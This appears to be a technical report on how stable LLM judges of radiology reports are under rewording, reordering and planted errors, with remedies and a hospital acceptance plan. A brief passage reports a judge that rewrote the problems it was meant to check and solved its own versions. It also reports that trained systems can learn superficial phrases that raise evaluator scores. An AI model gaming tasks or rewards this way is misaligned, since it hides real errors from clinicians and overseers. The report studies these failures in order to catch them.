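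Despite this equality, the results differed widely between aspects. For wrong or missing references to other scans and scan types, GREEN correctly scored the harmless errors higher, with an average of 91 against 69 for the serious ones. For severity, it wrongly scored the serious errors higher, with an average of 77 against 62 for the harmless ones. Each of these groups contains only 10 to 30 pairs, but the results suggest that GREEN's scoring depends on the kind of error.

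### How unchanged text hides an error

These averages are hard to compare and do not isolate clinical judgment, because the two groups of pairs differ in length. In the significant pairs, Li and colleagues kept much of the surrounding report so that the error would be the main difference. In the insignificant pairs, they often kept only the altered part so that metrics could not give a high score just because the rest matched. This makes the robustness test harder for measures of word overlap.

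A measure that only counts shared words would score a report with the wrong side above a correct paraphrase. Changing "left" to "right" in a 50-word report keeps 98% of its words, while rewriting "New left retrocardiac opacity" as "New opacity behind the heart on the left side" gives a nine-word phrase that shares only three words with the original.

GREEN's score also depends on how many findings a report contains. If each serious error occurs in a report with four findings and GREEN detects it, every such report scores 3/4, or 75. If each harmless pair contains one finding and GREEN wrongly counts a quarter of the harmless changes as serious errors, three-quarters of those pairs score 100 and the rest score 0, which also averages 75. Nearly equal averages could therefore occur even if GREEN judged every serious error and three-quarters of the harmless changes correctly, but they could also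 occur if it performed much worse.

Li and colleagues also tested whether scores fall steadily as errors become more serious (monotonicity). They rewrote four reports in five ways, from stylistic changes (group 0) through minor inaccuracies (group 1), one serious error (group 2) and several serious errors (group 3) to a logical contradiction (group 4). For all the metrics, the average score fell from group 0 to group 1, rose at group 2, fell at group 3 and rose again at group 4.

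The rise at group 2 means that a single serious error scored better than a harmless change. Li and colleagues attribute this to the amount of altered text. In the published example for group 1, "mild cardiomegaly" becomes "mild enlargement of the cardiac silhouette", which is a rewording even though the group is labelled as minor factual errors. The example for group 2 changes only which lobes of the lungs are affected. The contradictions in group 4 also needed only a small insertion, while group 3 had edits throughout the report. Four reports per group are too few to estimate the size of these effects.

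Language models given a general instruction to score similarity show the same tendency. In the experiment by Aksoy and colleagues, every model gave higher average scores as the unchanged text grew from nothing to 18 sentences. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently gave nearly perfect scores to pairs of 19-sentence texts that differed only by a negation in the middle sentence. Such scores may be reasonable for overall similarity, since 18 sentences are identical, but they would be unsuitable for evaluating X-ray reports, because a missed pneumothorax is just as dangerous in a long report as in a short one.

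Lu and colleagues partly addressed this problem by counting verdicts instead of averaging scores. They recorded whether an evaluator classed each ReEvalMed pair as a significant error. For evaluators that return a score, they chose the cut-off that maximized the lower of the two success rates.

| Evaluator | Significant errors detected | Insignificant changes tolerated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, one step | 91.5% | 84.0% |
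| CRIMSON | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| FineRadScore with GPT-5.1 | 86.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.1, one step | 98.5% | 42.5% |
| Hulu-Med-32B, one step | 100% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, one step | 96.5% | 8.0% |
| GREEN | 53.5% | 41.5% |
| BLEU | 19.0% | 19.0% |

BLEU's result shows the effect of the surrounding text. Guessing would give about 50% in both columns, and reversing all of BLEU's verdicts would give 81%. The surrounding text may also affect GREEN's result, because a fixed cut-off treats a long report and a short excerpt alike. The models that list errors directly are less affected, and their main weakness is objecting too often. Qwen3-8B, for example, detected nearly all the serious errors because it objected to nearly everything.

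Comparing the two rates also shows when improving one worsens the other. Splitting the task into two steps made Gemini 3 Pro more tolerant of harmless changes but lowered its detection of serious errors from 94% to 65%. A tester who ran only the invariance test would have missed this drop and recommended the change.

Each reference should have both a serious and a harmless rewrite, with the same surrounding text, to remove the difference in length. Lu and colleagues built their training data this way, with one rewrite of each kind for each of 2,000 reports.

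### Evaluators that grade from their own knowledge

An evaluator may also fail to react because it does not rely on the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with questions whose answers language models often know. For example, one question is who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. The original reference is Gianluigi Buffon, and the swapped reference is Joyce John II, a name taken from another question. The evaluator then grades two candidate answers, one naming Buffon and the other Joyce John II.

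The judge is instructed to grade against the reference, so the second candidate is correct under the swapped reference, even if that seems odd. Lee and colleagues tested 13 models on four sets of questions and checked the altered items by hand. These are the shares of correct verdicts on one set, NQ-Open, with randomly swapped references.

| Judge | Original reference, matching answer | Original reference, other answer | Swapped reference, original answer | Swapped reference, matching answer |
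| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 98.5% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.7% | 97.8% | 91.8% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.4% | 95.7% | 74.1% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.9% | 98.1% | 88.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.4% | 98.1% | 83.6% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 97.1% | 92.6% | 98.7% |

GPT-4o rejected nearly three-quarters of the answers that matched the swapped reference. A sensitivity test that used only candidates that agreed with the original reference would miss this failure, because GPT-4o correctly switched from accepting to rejecting those candidates at least 86% of the time. The test therefore also needs candidates that agree with the altered reference. In the pleural effusion example, a candidate that describes fluid on the right should score 0.67 against the original reference and 1.00 against the version with the error.

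The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B accepted answers that matched the swapped reference, but it also wrongly accepted 16% of the original answers, which now contradicted the reference. A smaller reasoning model, Qwen3 4B, did this in 76% of cases on a set of science questions. Such an evaluator gives credit for factually correct answers even when they contradict the reference.

Several results suggest that the judges' own beliefs cause these failures. When Lee and colleagues swapped in an answer that the judge had given, the loss of accuracy nearly disappeared. The loss was larger when the new reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one, and it was small for questions about facts that change quickly, where a model has less reason to be confident. Larger models did not reliably do better, although GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every dataset.

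Instructing GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its drop in accuracy from 37.3 points with the ordinary prompt to 22.5. Asking it to reason first increased the drop to 40.3 points, although the same request helped when the false reference was plausible. Lee and colleagues read 50 explanations in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the model had used its own knowledge instead of the reference.

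Real references contain mistakes, but it would be better for the evaluator to grade against the reference and report a suspected mistake separately, so that an expert can decide. Some people might prefer an evaluator that gives no credit for Joyce John II, but that evaluator would be changing the grading standard without reporting the change.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar insensitivity to written grading criteria. They reversed the criterion for 1,000 health conversations and kept the answers fixed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. Some verdicts should stay the same after a reversal, although they expected all of them to change. For example, an answer that gives no dose fails both "states the correct dose" and "states a wrong dose". The judge is also a small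 model, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

### When judges do follow the reference

*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports nearly the opposite result. Its judges check the values that an AI agent enters when it uses a software tool, such as a rental car's identification number. A separate model reads the whole task history and writes a reference that states the expected value and where it comes from.

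Ma and colleagues took up to 500 references per benchmark that named the correct value and replaced that value with a wrong one, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. On the two benchmarks whose wrong values came from real models, the four judges' acceptance rates after the change fell by 15 to 57 percentage points for correct values and rose by 20 to 58 points for wrong ones.

AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct value receives a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, fell from 92–100% to 43–78%. A judge that followed the altered references completely would have scored near 0%, because it would have preferred the wrong values. The altered references strongly influenced these judges but didn't decide every verdict, because the judges could also see part of the agent's history, which sometimes supported the correct value.

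The third benchmark, FinTrace, used fixed rules to produce wrong values, and the judges seldom accepted them even before the change. After the change, acceptance of the wrong values rose by at most 20 points and AUROC stayed above 80%. Judges may be more likely to reject wrong values that look implausible, as they were with random names in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

The results most likely differ because the judges could have learned some of the facts in training but not others. A language model may have learned who won a football award, but it would not have learned the number of a rental car. The choice of models probably matters less, since both studies tested related Qwen3 models, although Ma and colleagues did not test general-purpose frontier models.

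Radiology seems to lie between these cases. An evaluator given only two reports has no access to the patient's X-ray, and GREEN's scores did fall when *CTest-Metric* inserted errors into the references. But a model may still be biased toward common findings and against rare ones, such as a heart on the right side of the chest. A tester could check this by comparing how often the evaluator accepts correct candidates when the reference describes a common finding and when it describes a rare one.

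In fields where the evaluator may already know the answer, the overall flip rate can understate how much paraphrasing affects verdicts that depend on the reference. Suppose an evaluator grades 100 answers but relies on the reference for only 40 of them. If paraphrasing the references changes four verdicts, all among those 40, the flip rate is 4% overall but 10% where the reference matters. To identify the 40, the tester can also have the evaluator grade every answer against a reference with the opposite meaning and see which verdicts change. The tester needs to repeat each grading several times, because a verdict that changes by chance could otherwise put an answer in the wrong group.

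## Making evaluators depend less on order and wording

Developers can make an evaluator more consistent by changing its instruction, the texts it receives, the number of times it grades, or the way it compares the texts. Any of these changes can also make it miss real errors, so a tester should repeat the invariance and sensitivity tests afterwards. Most published experiments on such remedies either reworded the candidates or compared two answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about reworded references.

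### Telling the evaluator to ignore style

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the instruction, which needs no extra model calls but isn't reliable. FineRadScore's instruction already told the model to ignore style, and Claude 3 Opus still made an average of 3.5 needless corrections per paraphrase.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested warnings on newer models. The judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair in which a language model had made the wrong answer more attractive, for instance by adding invented citations or professional formatting. One prompt warned the judge about the specific bias. Another procedure asked the judge to decide, criticise its own verdict for signs of the bias, and decide again. The table shows how often the judge picked the correct answer, out of 500 pairs.

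| Judge and distraction | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, citations | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, citations | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B, citations | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, formatting | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, formatting | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B, formatting | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |

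The warning helped a lot against citations, but all three judges did very slightly worse with formatting, which is closer to a difference in style. Self-critique helped in every row but required additional model calls. None of the judges had a reference to compare the answers with.

A warning also has to distinguish style from content. Yin and colleagues treated a confident tone as another distraction, and warning the judges about it helped two of the three. But in a radiology report, "may represent pneumonia" and "represents pneumonia" mean different things, so an instruction to ignore tone could make the evaluator miss an error.

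### Rewriting both texts in one style

A developer can also remove differences in style before grading. Ordinary code can strip bold type, bullet points and line breaks with little computation and without changing the words. This may be worth doing because some judges strongly favour formatted text. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted and one in plain prose. Four of the judges chose the formatted answer more often than the plain one, by 40 to 76 percentage points. Two people who judged a sample of 30 pairs chose the formatted answer only 57% of the time. Code that strips headings from radiology reports has to copy each heading into the sentences under it, or readers won't know which organ "No abnormality" refers to.

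Rewriting the sentences themselves requires a language model. In ReXamine-Global, rewriting the references made FineRadScore agree more closely with the physicians at five of six hospitals. But the candidates were near-copies of the rewritten references, so the improvement would probably be smaller for ordinary candidates.

Rewriting can also hide an error. If the model drops a hedge from the reference, as models often do, a candidate that overstates the same finding will match the rewritten reference, and the evaluator will miss the error. Experts can check the rewritten references once and store them, but they can't check every new candidate, and rewriting each candidate takes an extra model call.

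### Combining verdicts from several references or orders

Another approach is to grade each candidate against several equivalent versions of the reference and combine the verdicts. If the evaluator is wrong on 10% of candidates with each version and the errors are independent, the majority verdict from three versions is wrong on 2.8%. If the errors fall on the same candidates with every version, the rate stays at 10%.

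Using more references seems to improve accuracy only slightly. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that 11 judges averaged 81.4% accuracy with one reference, 81.8% with two, 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. Several frontier models wrote these references, so they differed in content as well as wording. The compute required rises in proportion to the number of references.

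Paraphrasing one expert's reference is closer to what a hospital would do. *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (2023) used a language model to write the paraphrases, and GPT-3.5 rated 94.6% of them as keeping the meaning. The paper describes manual filtering as unnecessary. But if each paraphrase independently had a 5.4% chance of changing the meaning, about 24% of references with five paraphrases would have at least one that did.

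When a candidate is scored against several paraphrases of the reference, taking the median score is safer than taking the highest. If one paraphrase wrongly moves an effusion to the right, a candidate with the same mistake gets full marks against that version, and taking the highest score would excuse the error. *RevisEval* (2024) adapts the reference to the response under evaluation, which raised accuracy on a set of general questions by one to two points. In radiology, a reference adapted this way could copy the candidate's errors.

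A developer can also average the grades over reorderings of one reference. Averaging over every permitted order removes the effect of order, apart from chance, because the set of orders is the same whichever one the developer starts with. The five-sentence CT report would need 24 gradings per candidate, so a real system would use a sample of the orders.

Averaging verdicts over many orders makes them more consistent, but it doesn't remove an error that always goes in the same direction. Opus made about 0.3 needless corrections per report after shuffling. Needless corrections can only raise the error count, so the average would still be about 0.3 too high. The median would be right for any report where most orders cause no needless correction.

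The most closely related experiment swaps the order of two competing answers. Soumik had judges grade each pair in both orders, kept the verdict if it was the same both times, and otherwise recorded a tie. This doubled the cost and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human preferences by 4.7 points on 400 pairs. The gain was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The judges already had almost no preference for either position, so swapping had little bias to remove.

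### How RadSEM compares findings

The remaining remedy is to split both reports into small units before matching them, as RadSEM does. GPT-5 splits the reports and matches the units, and fixed code calculates the score.

The model first rewrites the Findings section of each report separately, under the same rules, into atomic statements that each name one site and one normal or abnormal finding. For example, "No enlargement or increased density is observed in both pulmonary hila" becomes four statements, two for each hilum (the area where vessels and airways enter the lung). If a report mentions a paired organ without giving a side, the model writes one statement for the left and one for the right. It leaves out headings, recommendations and comparisons with earlier scans.

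Next, the model pairs statements from the two reports that describe the same finding, unless they contradict each other. One statement may match several others, because one report may describe a finding more broadly. The model also labels how closely the statements correspond in site, abnormality and details such as size, severity and expressions of uncertainty.

The code then gives each pair a weight:

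w = (1/3)ᵏ × d

Here k is the number of respects in which one statement is only a part of the other, as with "left upper lobe" and "left lung". The factor d is 1 if the details are equivalent, 0.75 if they partly agree and 0.5 if they don't agree at all. The code adds the weights to get the matched credit M, with a limit of 1 per statement. It does this separately for abnormal and normal findings and calculates

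F = 2M / (2M + U)

where U is the number of unmatched statements in both reports. The final score is 0.9 times F for abnormal findings plus 0.1 times F for normal ones.

In an example from Yang and colleagues, the candidate matches four abnormal findings in a chest X-ray report but calls a mildly curved spine and a prominent aorta normal. For abnormal findings, M is 4 and U is 2, so F is 8/10 = 0.80. For normal findings, fifteen statements match and the two false ones don't, so F is 30/32 = 0.94. The overall score is 0.81, and readers can see which two findings lowered it.

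If every statement in a class has a match, a gentler formula applies:

F = 1 − (0.25/√n) × (1 − q)

where n is the number of matched pairs and q is their average weight. Suppose a candidate repeats all four abnormal findings but drops the hedge from one. Even if that pair gets the lowest detail weight, 0.5, the score is still about 0.99. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may penalise such differences too little where details decide treatment.

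The RadSEM test used five versions of each of 2,448 reports. The first only reworded and reordered the report, the next three changed one, two or all of its abnormal findings to normal ones, and the last reversed every statement. RadSEM ranked all five correctly for 81.9% of reports, compared with 22.4% for RaTEScore and 5.3% for GREEN. RadSEM scored the reworded version above the version with a single error in 95.1% of cases. Allowing each candidate statement to match only one reference statement lowered the share of fully correct rankings to 67.2%, so the result depends on the matching rules as well as on splitting reports into statements.

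This test favours RadSEM, because its own splitting rules produced the statements that were then altered, and GPT-5 both wrote the altered reports and did the matching. The published results are rankings, so they don't show how much rewording alone lowered the score. A simpler task tested whether each metric ranked a synonymous rewrite above one with the opposite meaning. RadSEM was right on 597 of 599 items and GREEN on 587.

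### Why order drops out and where errors enter

A reference might read "There is a nodule in the right upper lobe. There is a small left pleural effusion. Heart size is normal." The candidate mentions the nodule and the normal heart but omits the effusion. Under RadSEM's rules, one of the two abnormal statements matches and so does the normal one, so F is 2/3 for abnormal findings and 1 for normal ones, and the score is 0.70. Reordering the reference sentences doesn't change these counts if the split and the matches stay the same, so all six orders give 0.70.

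That condition matters because GPT-5 still receives the sentences in the report's order when it splits and matches them. A developer could instead split each independent sentence on its own and sort the statements alphabetically before matching. The matching model would then receive the same input regardless of the sentence order, and only chance could change the verdict.

Splitting the reference into a list removes the sensitivity to order, but the split can introduce mistakes. The table shows how three such mistakes would affect the example.

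| Reference after splitting | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Correct list, in any order | 0.70 |
| Effusion missing | 1.00 |
| Effusion without its side, so the rules create one on each side | 0.55 |
| "Nodule in the right lung" instead of "right upper lobe" | 0.46 |

If rewording the reference makes any of these mistakes more likely, the score still depends on wording. The missing effusion is the most dangerous case because the candidate's omission goes undetected and the score looks perfect.

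Such mistakes are common enough to matter. For *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 extracted findings twice from each of 22,763 sentences. Where both runs named a finding, the names agreed in 97.1% of cases. The exact locations agreed in only 81.8%, which rose to 92.2% after a further step completed the locations. The same model then settled disagreements in another pass, and an expert decided the remaining cases. This process is practical for a fixed set of references but too slow for every new candidate.

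Better instructions can prevent some losses when a model splits a report. The splitting prompt in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) requires the model to copy words such as "no" and "possible" exactly, to keep side, severity and size with the finding they describe, and to infer nothing. Corbière and colleagues store each finding's side, measurements and comparison with earlier scans in separate fields.

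Splitting can also break the links between findings. If the reference also includes "It has grown since the previous scan", RadSEM leaves out the comparison, so a candidate would get the same score whether it described the nodule as larger or smaller. An evaluator that keeps comparisons should consider dependent sentences together when splitting them, so that "it" still refers to the nodule.

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) show that checking facts separately can miss errors in how they are linked. They rearranged true events from summaries of books and television episodes to tell a false story. In one example, a woman's outing with another man seems to provoke violence that had happened earlier. FactScore, which checks atomic facts one by one, could not distinguish the true summaries from the false ones when it used GPT-4o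 mini (AUROC 50%, the same as chance). The same model reached 64% when it judged the whole text. Checking findings separately would usually do less harm in radiology, because many are independent, but "The left lung has therefore collapsed" loses its cause when it stands alone.

### Fixed fields for coronary CT

Coronary CT reports describe a small number of arteries, so Ye and colleagues could replace free statements with fixed fields. Their metric uses keyword rules, rather than a language model, to record each finding's vessel, segment, abnormality (plaque or stenosis) and severity or plaque type. It also has fields for whole vessels and for the patient. If one report describes segments and the other only whole vessels, the metric compares them at the vessel level. This avoids penalising a difference in reporting style, but it also lets a candidate report leave out the segments without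 losing points.

The score is a weighted average of how well the fields agree. Ye and colleagues fitted the weights to radiologists' scores for 70 cases, using linear regression with non-negative weights. On 30 other cases, the metric's correlation with the radiologists' scores was 0.97, compared with 0.70 for the next-best metric. All 100 cases came from one hospital and one report generator, so the weights may fit less well elsewhere. When radiologists chose the better of two generated reports, the metric agreed with them in only 115 of 160 comparisons (71.9%). Ye and colleagues suggest that the metric gives too little weight to differences between segments.

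The wording test replaced words of degree with percentages. The metric's score did not drop, while the score from CIDEr, a word-overlap measure, fell by 0.50. "Severe" and "80%" lead to the same severity grade, so the result mainly shows that the keyword rules recognise percentages. The test did not cover other synonyms, changes in sentence structure or reordering.

Unusual phrases are a greater risk, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may miss them. When the comparison needs a value for an abnormality that the rules did not find, the metric treats it as normal. So if the rules overlook an oddly worded stenosis in the reference, a candidate that correctly reports the stenosis looks wrong. Scores did fall steadily as Ye and colleagues removed more clinical information.

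### AgentsEval's paraphrase results

*AgentsEval* chooses the features to compare separately for each report. One language-model agent draws up a pool of important features from a sample of references, and another selects from the pool and adds features to suit the particular reference. Two more agents find the value of each feature in the reference and in the candidate. A final agent gives 1 point for equivalent values, 0.5 for similar ones and 0 for different ones, and the score is the average. A false finding in the candidate may therefore go unnoticed if it fits none of the chosen features.

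The table gives average scores out of 100 for altered versions of 100 chest CT reports and 100 eye scan reports. The eye scan reports had no separate results for Findings and Impressions.

| Alteration | CT Findings | CT Impressions | Eye reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light paraphrase | 97.0 | 80.3 | 78.3 |
| Moderate paraphrase | 96.7 | 79.5 | 77.7 |
| Strong paraphrase | 96.5 | 80.1 | 78.2 |
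| Mild change in meaning | 76.6 | 47.0 | 56.0 |
| Moderate change in meaning | 35.4 | 25.9 | 33.5 |
| Severe change in meaning | 10.6 | 10.7 | 15.3 |

Heavier paraphrasing made almost no difference to the evaluator's scores, whereas BLEU fell from 23.8 to 8.0 between the light and strong paraphrases of the CT Findings. But scores for Impressions and eye reports fell by about 20 points even with a light paraphrase. The paper gives no scores for exact copies, so it is unclear whether the rewording or the evaluator's own mistakes caused this drop. Its example of a mild change is "tiny lesion" becoming "small lesion", which many clinicians would ignore, so some of the evaluator's apparent sensitivity may be excessive.

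Dividing the work among agents seems to add little. On two datasets with physicians' error annotations, AgentsEval's rank correlations were 0.933 and 0.927. A single model given a detailed prompt reached 0.932 and 0.919 with fewer calls.

### Whether splitting helps in itself

Comparisons between complete systems can't answer this question, because the systems also differ in model, prompt and scoring formula. Zhang held the model and inputs fixed and kept the level of detail in the instructions similar. The judges could split the candidate, the reference, or both, or use a holistic rubric that told them to split neither. The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy on two sets of questions, ASQA and TruthfulQA. The difficult candidates were incomplete answers in ASQA and common misconceptions in TruthfulQA. The last column shows how many tokens (pieces of text) the model read and wrote per ASQA verdict.

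| What the judge split | ASQA | TruthfulQA | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 72.0% | 96.8% | 410 |
| Candidate | 56.5% | 97.8% | 475 |
| Reference | 93.3% | 97.3% | 526 |
| Both | 80.3% | 98.0% | 701 |

Splitting the candidate into claims made the judge worse at noticing omissions, because the list of claims does not include what the candidate left out. Splitting the reference helped greatly but used 28% more tokens than the holistic rubric. On 60 items that Zhang labelled by hand, judging incomplete answers more leniently, the ranking reversed and splitting the reference came last for all three models. Missing findings matter in radiology, which is a reason to split the reference, but the evaluator also has to check the candidate for false findings.

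Splitting can also lower accuracy when the task is to check a short claim. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) gave models a claim and the evidence for or against it. Qwen3.5-122B's F1 score was 87.6% when it judged the whole claim and 81.5% to 83.5% with three methods of splitting it. One reason is that the judge may reject a correct claim because it rejected a single part. On longer texts, according to one of the two model judges, 98.5% of the statements produced by the best method followed from the source. At that rate, if errors were independent, about a quarter of reports with 20 statements would contain at least one unsupported statement.

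Zhang's small robustness tests don't show that splitting the candidate makes verdicts steadier than using the holistic rubric. On 50 ASQA items, adding an irrelevant notice to the reference changed two verdicts for each of two models when they split the candidate, and three or four when they used the rubric. A difference of one or two verdicts could easily be chance. Replacing the reference with one from another question changed 34% to 50% of the ASQA verdicts but at most 5% on 40 TruthfulQA items, where the judges may have relied on their own knowledge.

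## Setting requirements for high-stakes use

How stable an evaluator has to be depends on what people do with its verdicts. A flip rate of 7% may be tolerable in a research comparison and unacceptable in an emergency department. The use also determines whether it is worse to flag a harmless difference in wording or to miss a difference in meaning.

### Four uses

| Use | Costlier mistake | Stability that matters |
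| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking systems in research | Usually the false alarm | Average, compared between systems |
| Approving a system for release | Missed difference | Average for common errors, worst case for dangerous ones |
| Supplying the reward in training | Missed difference | Worst case |
| Checking single outputs in service | Missed difference | Worst case |

In a research ranking, evaluator errors that affect every system equally mostly cancel out. Wrongly rejecting reports over their wording often affects systems unequally, because it penalises those whose style differs most from the references. Suppose 70% of system X's reports and 66% of system Y's are acceptable. If harmless wording lowers X's score by 8 percentage points and Y's by only 2, X scores 62% and Y scores 64%, so the worse system ranks higher.

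Before a release, missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm, because the system can repeat the error on every patient, while a false alarm takes up some expert time. Suppose a hospital accepts only systems that make serious errors in fewer than 5% of reports. A system that makes them in 6% of reports will pass if the evaluator detects three-quarters of them, because its measured rate will be 4.5%. The hospital can correct for this if it knows the detection rate, but not if that rate varies unpredictably with the wording of the references.

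When an evaluator's scores are used to train a system, the system learns to write whatever earns a high score. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, found three healthcare studies that used a judge this way, and warned that a system can learn superficial features that raise its scores without improving its work. For example, an evaluator might accept "A small pneumothorax cannot be excluded" whether the reference reports a pneumothorax or rules one out. One such phrase hardly affects average accuracy, but training could lead the system to use it in every report. False alarms also do some harm, because they teach the system to copy the references' house style.

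Once an evaluator is in use, a wrong verdict can affect a patient even if the evaluator performs well on average. A radiologist usually loses a few minutes to each false alarm, but staff may start ignoring alerts if there are too many.

### What healthcare studies have checked

Published studies rarely test evaluators this thoroughly. Of the 49 healthcare studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed, 13 involved no human experts, and the other 36 involved a median of three. Only 13 studies tested for any kind of bias, and three tested whether order affected the verdict. None checked whether verdicts were stable over time.

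A larger review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers 134 studies. It summarises three common measures of agreement between LLM judges and experts, but doesn't give the overall share of studies that compared the two.

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement rate | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
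| Correlation | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

Even if no study appears twice, these figures come from at most 36 of the 134 studies. They also depend on how researchers define agreement. In one study, the judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. An acceptance plan therefore has to specify in advance how it will measure agreement with experts.

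*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes failures that go well beyond unstable verdicts. Judges rewarded fluent text that contained factual errors and confused long-standing diagnoses with new ones. One judge changed the matching problems it was supposed to check and then solved its own versions. Judges can also miss errors made by systems from their own model family.

Small changes in the instruction made judges stricter or more lenient. When researchers altered the medical concepts that Claude Opus 4.6 had to check, its agreement with human annotators fell from a kappa of 0.78 to 0.24. The review doesn't list sensitivity to the reference's wording among the failures, perhaps because so few studies have tested it.

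### Official guidance and proposed limits

The most relevant official guidance is *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's ten members include the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance tells testers to compare LLM judges with human judgments on a representative sample, check the LLM judges for bias and calibration, and keep full logs that include the model version and settings. For risk assessment, it suggests using worst-case statistics.

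The guidance does not mention rewording the reference. A representative sample doesn't test the effect of rewording, because it normally contains each reference in only one wording. An evaluator could agree well with experts on that sample and still change its verdict if a radiologist wrote "endotracheal tube" instead of "ETT". The guidance also excludes the interpretation of results from its scope and sets no pass marks.

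This section builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST invited comments until March 31, 2026, and its notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes adoption of such practices as voluntary.

A hospital that wants numerical limits has to rely on researchers' proposals. MedJUDGE, a framework by Li, Akhtar and colleagues, sorts uses into three tiers of clinical risk. The error rate of the whole evaluation system should stay below 30% in research and education, 10% where a human verifies the result, and 5% where the verdict can directly influence care. In every tier, scores should also vary by less than 5% when the same content appears in a different order. Li, Akhtar and colleagues call these figures starting points that still need testing on clinical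 tasks.

The limit on how much reordering may change a score should also depend on the risk, as the framework's error limits do. A 5% change may not matter in a research ranking, but it could matter a great deal if it moves a report below the threshold for review. The framework's bias tests cover order, scoring scale and length, but not paraphrase.

A majority vote may not meet the strictest limit, because judges share errors. Li, Akhtar and colleagues assume a correlation of 0.6 between the errors of three judges from one model family. At that correlation, if each judge is wrong 15% of the time, the majority is still wrong about 11% of the time.

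### An acceptance plan for overnight X-ray reports

Suppose three hospitals use an AI system to draft chest X-ray reports overnight, and emergency doctors act on the drafts. In the morning, a radiologist writes the final report without seeing the draft. The evaluator compares the draft with the final report, which serves as the reference. If it finds a clinically significant error in the draft, it raises an alert, and a radiologist reviews the case and calls the treating doctor if necessary. The evaluator also scores each draft from 0 to 100, and the hospitals use these scores to track the system's quality from month to month.

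The limits in this plan are illustrative. Another group of hospitals might reasonably choose different ones.

| Part of the plan | Illustrative requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Difference policy | The head of radiology, an emergency physician, the patient-safety officer and the tester sign and date it before the test |
| Sites and styles | 200 studies from each hospital, covering terse notes, full sentences and reports with headings |
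| Drafts | 300 with no significant error and 300 with a serious error that the evaluator flags using the original reference |
| Variants | Four per reference: new order, synonyms and abbreviations, new syntax, another hospital's style |
| Lost alerts | At most 1 of the 300 serious errors goes unflagged with any variant |
| New false alerts | At most 5 percentage points above the rate from repeated grading, including the margin of error |
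| Score changes | Average shift within ±2 points at each hospital, including the margin of error |
| Matched sensitivity test | At most 8 of 300 planted errors missed in the original wording, and at most 8 in the reworded version |
| Missing verdicts | Each one counts as a failure in the test and goes to a radiologist in service |

The evaluator's supplier can comment on the difference policy but doesn't sign it. Two experts each check all 2,400 variants before the test. At one minute per variant, this takes each of them 40 hours.

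The limit on lost alerts is a worst-case requirement, so a study fails if any of its four variants loses the alert. Chance failures count too, because they are just as dangerous for the patient. With one lost alert in 300 studies, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is 1.6%. With two it is 2.1%, so hospitals that want to rule out a rate of 2% can allow only one. This test is demanding. An evaluator with a true rate of 0.2% would pass about 88% of the time, but one with a rate of 0.5% only 56% of the time.

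The 2% limit applies to the three hospitals together. Each contributes only 100 drafts with serious errors, so even if a hospital loses no alerts, its upper limit is about 3%. Proving the 2% limit separately for each hospital would take about three times as many studies.

The limit on false alerts is an average because the extra reviews they cause add up over many reports. Suppose the system writes 100 drafts a night, five of which contain a serious error. An extra 5 percentage points of false alerts means about five more reviews a day. Losing 1.6% of the alerts for serious errors could mean up to 29 missed errors a year, so even an evaluator that passes shouldn't be the only safeguard. The radiologist could also check the draft before signing the final report.

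Score changes need their own limit because a small change can cross an important threshold while a larger one does not. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026) had LLM evaluators compare answers with references and score them from 1 to 5. One analysis grouped scores of 1 to 3 as low accuracy and 4 or 5 as high, so a change from 3 to 4 crosses the threshold but a change from 1 to 3 does not. They also graded every answer 50 times and compared four versions of the instruction. Their design is a useful model for the repeated gradings in this plan, although they did not reword the references.

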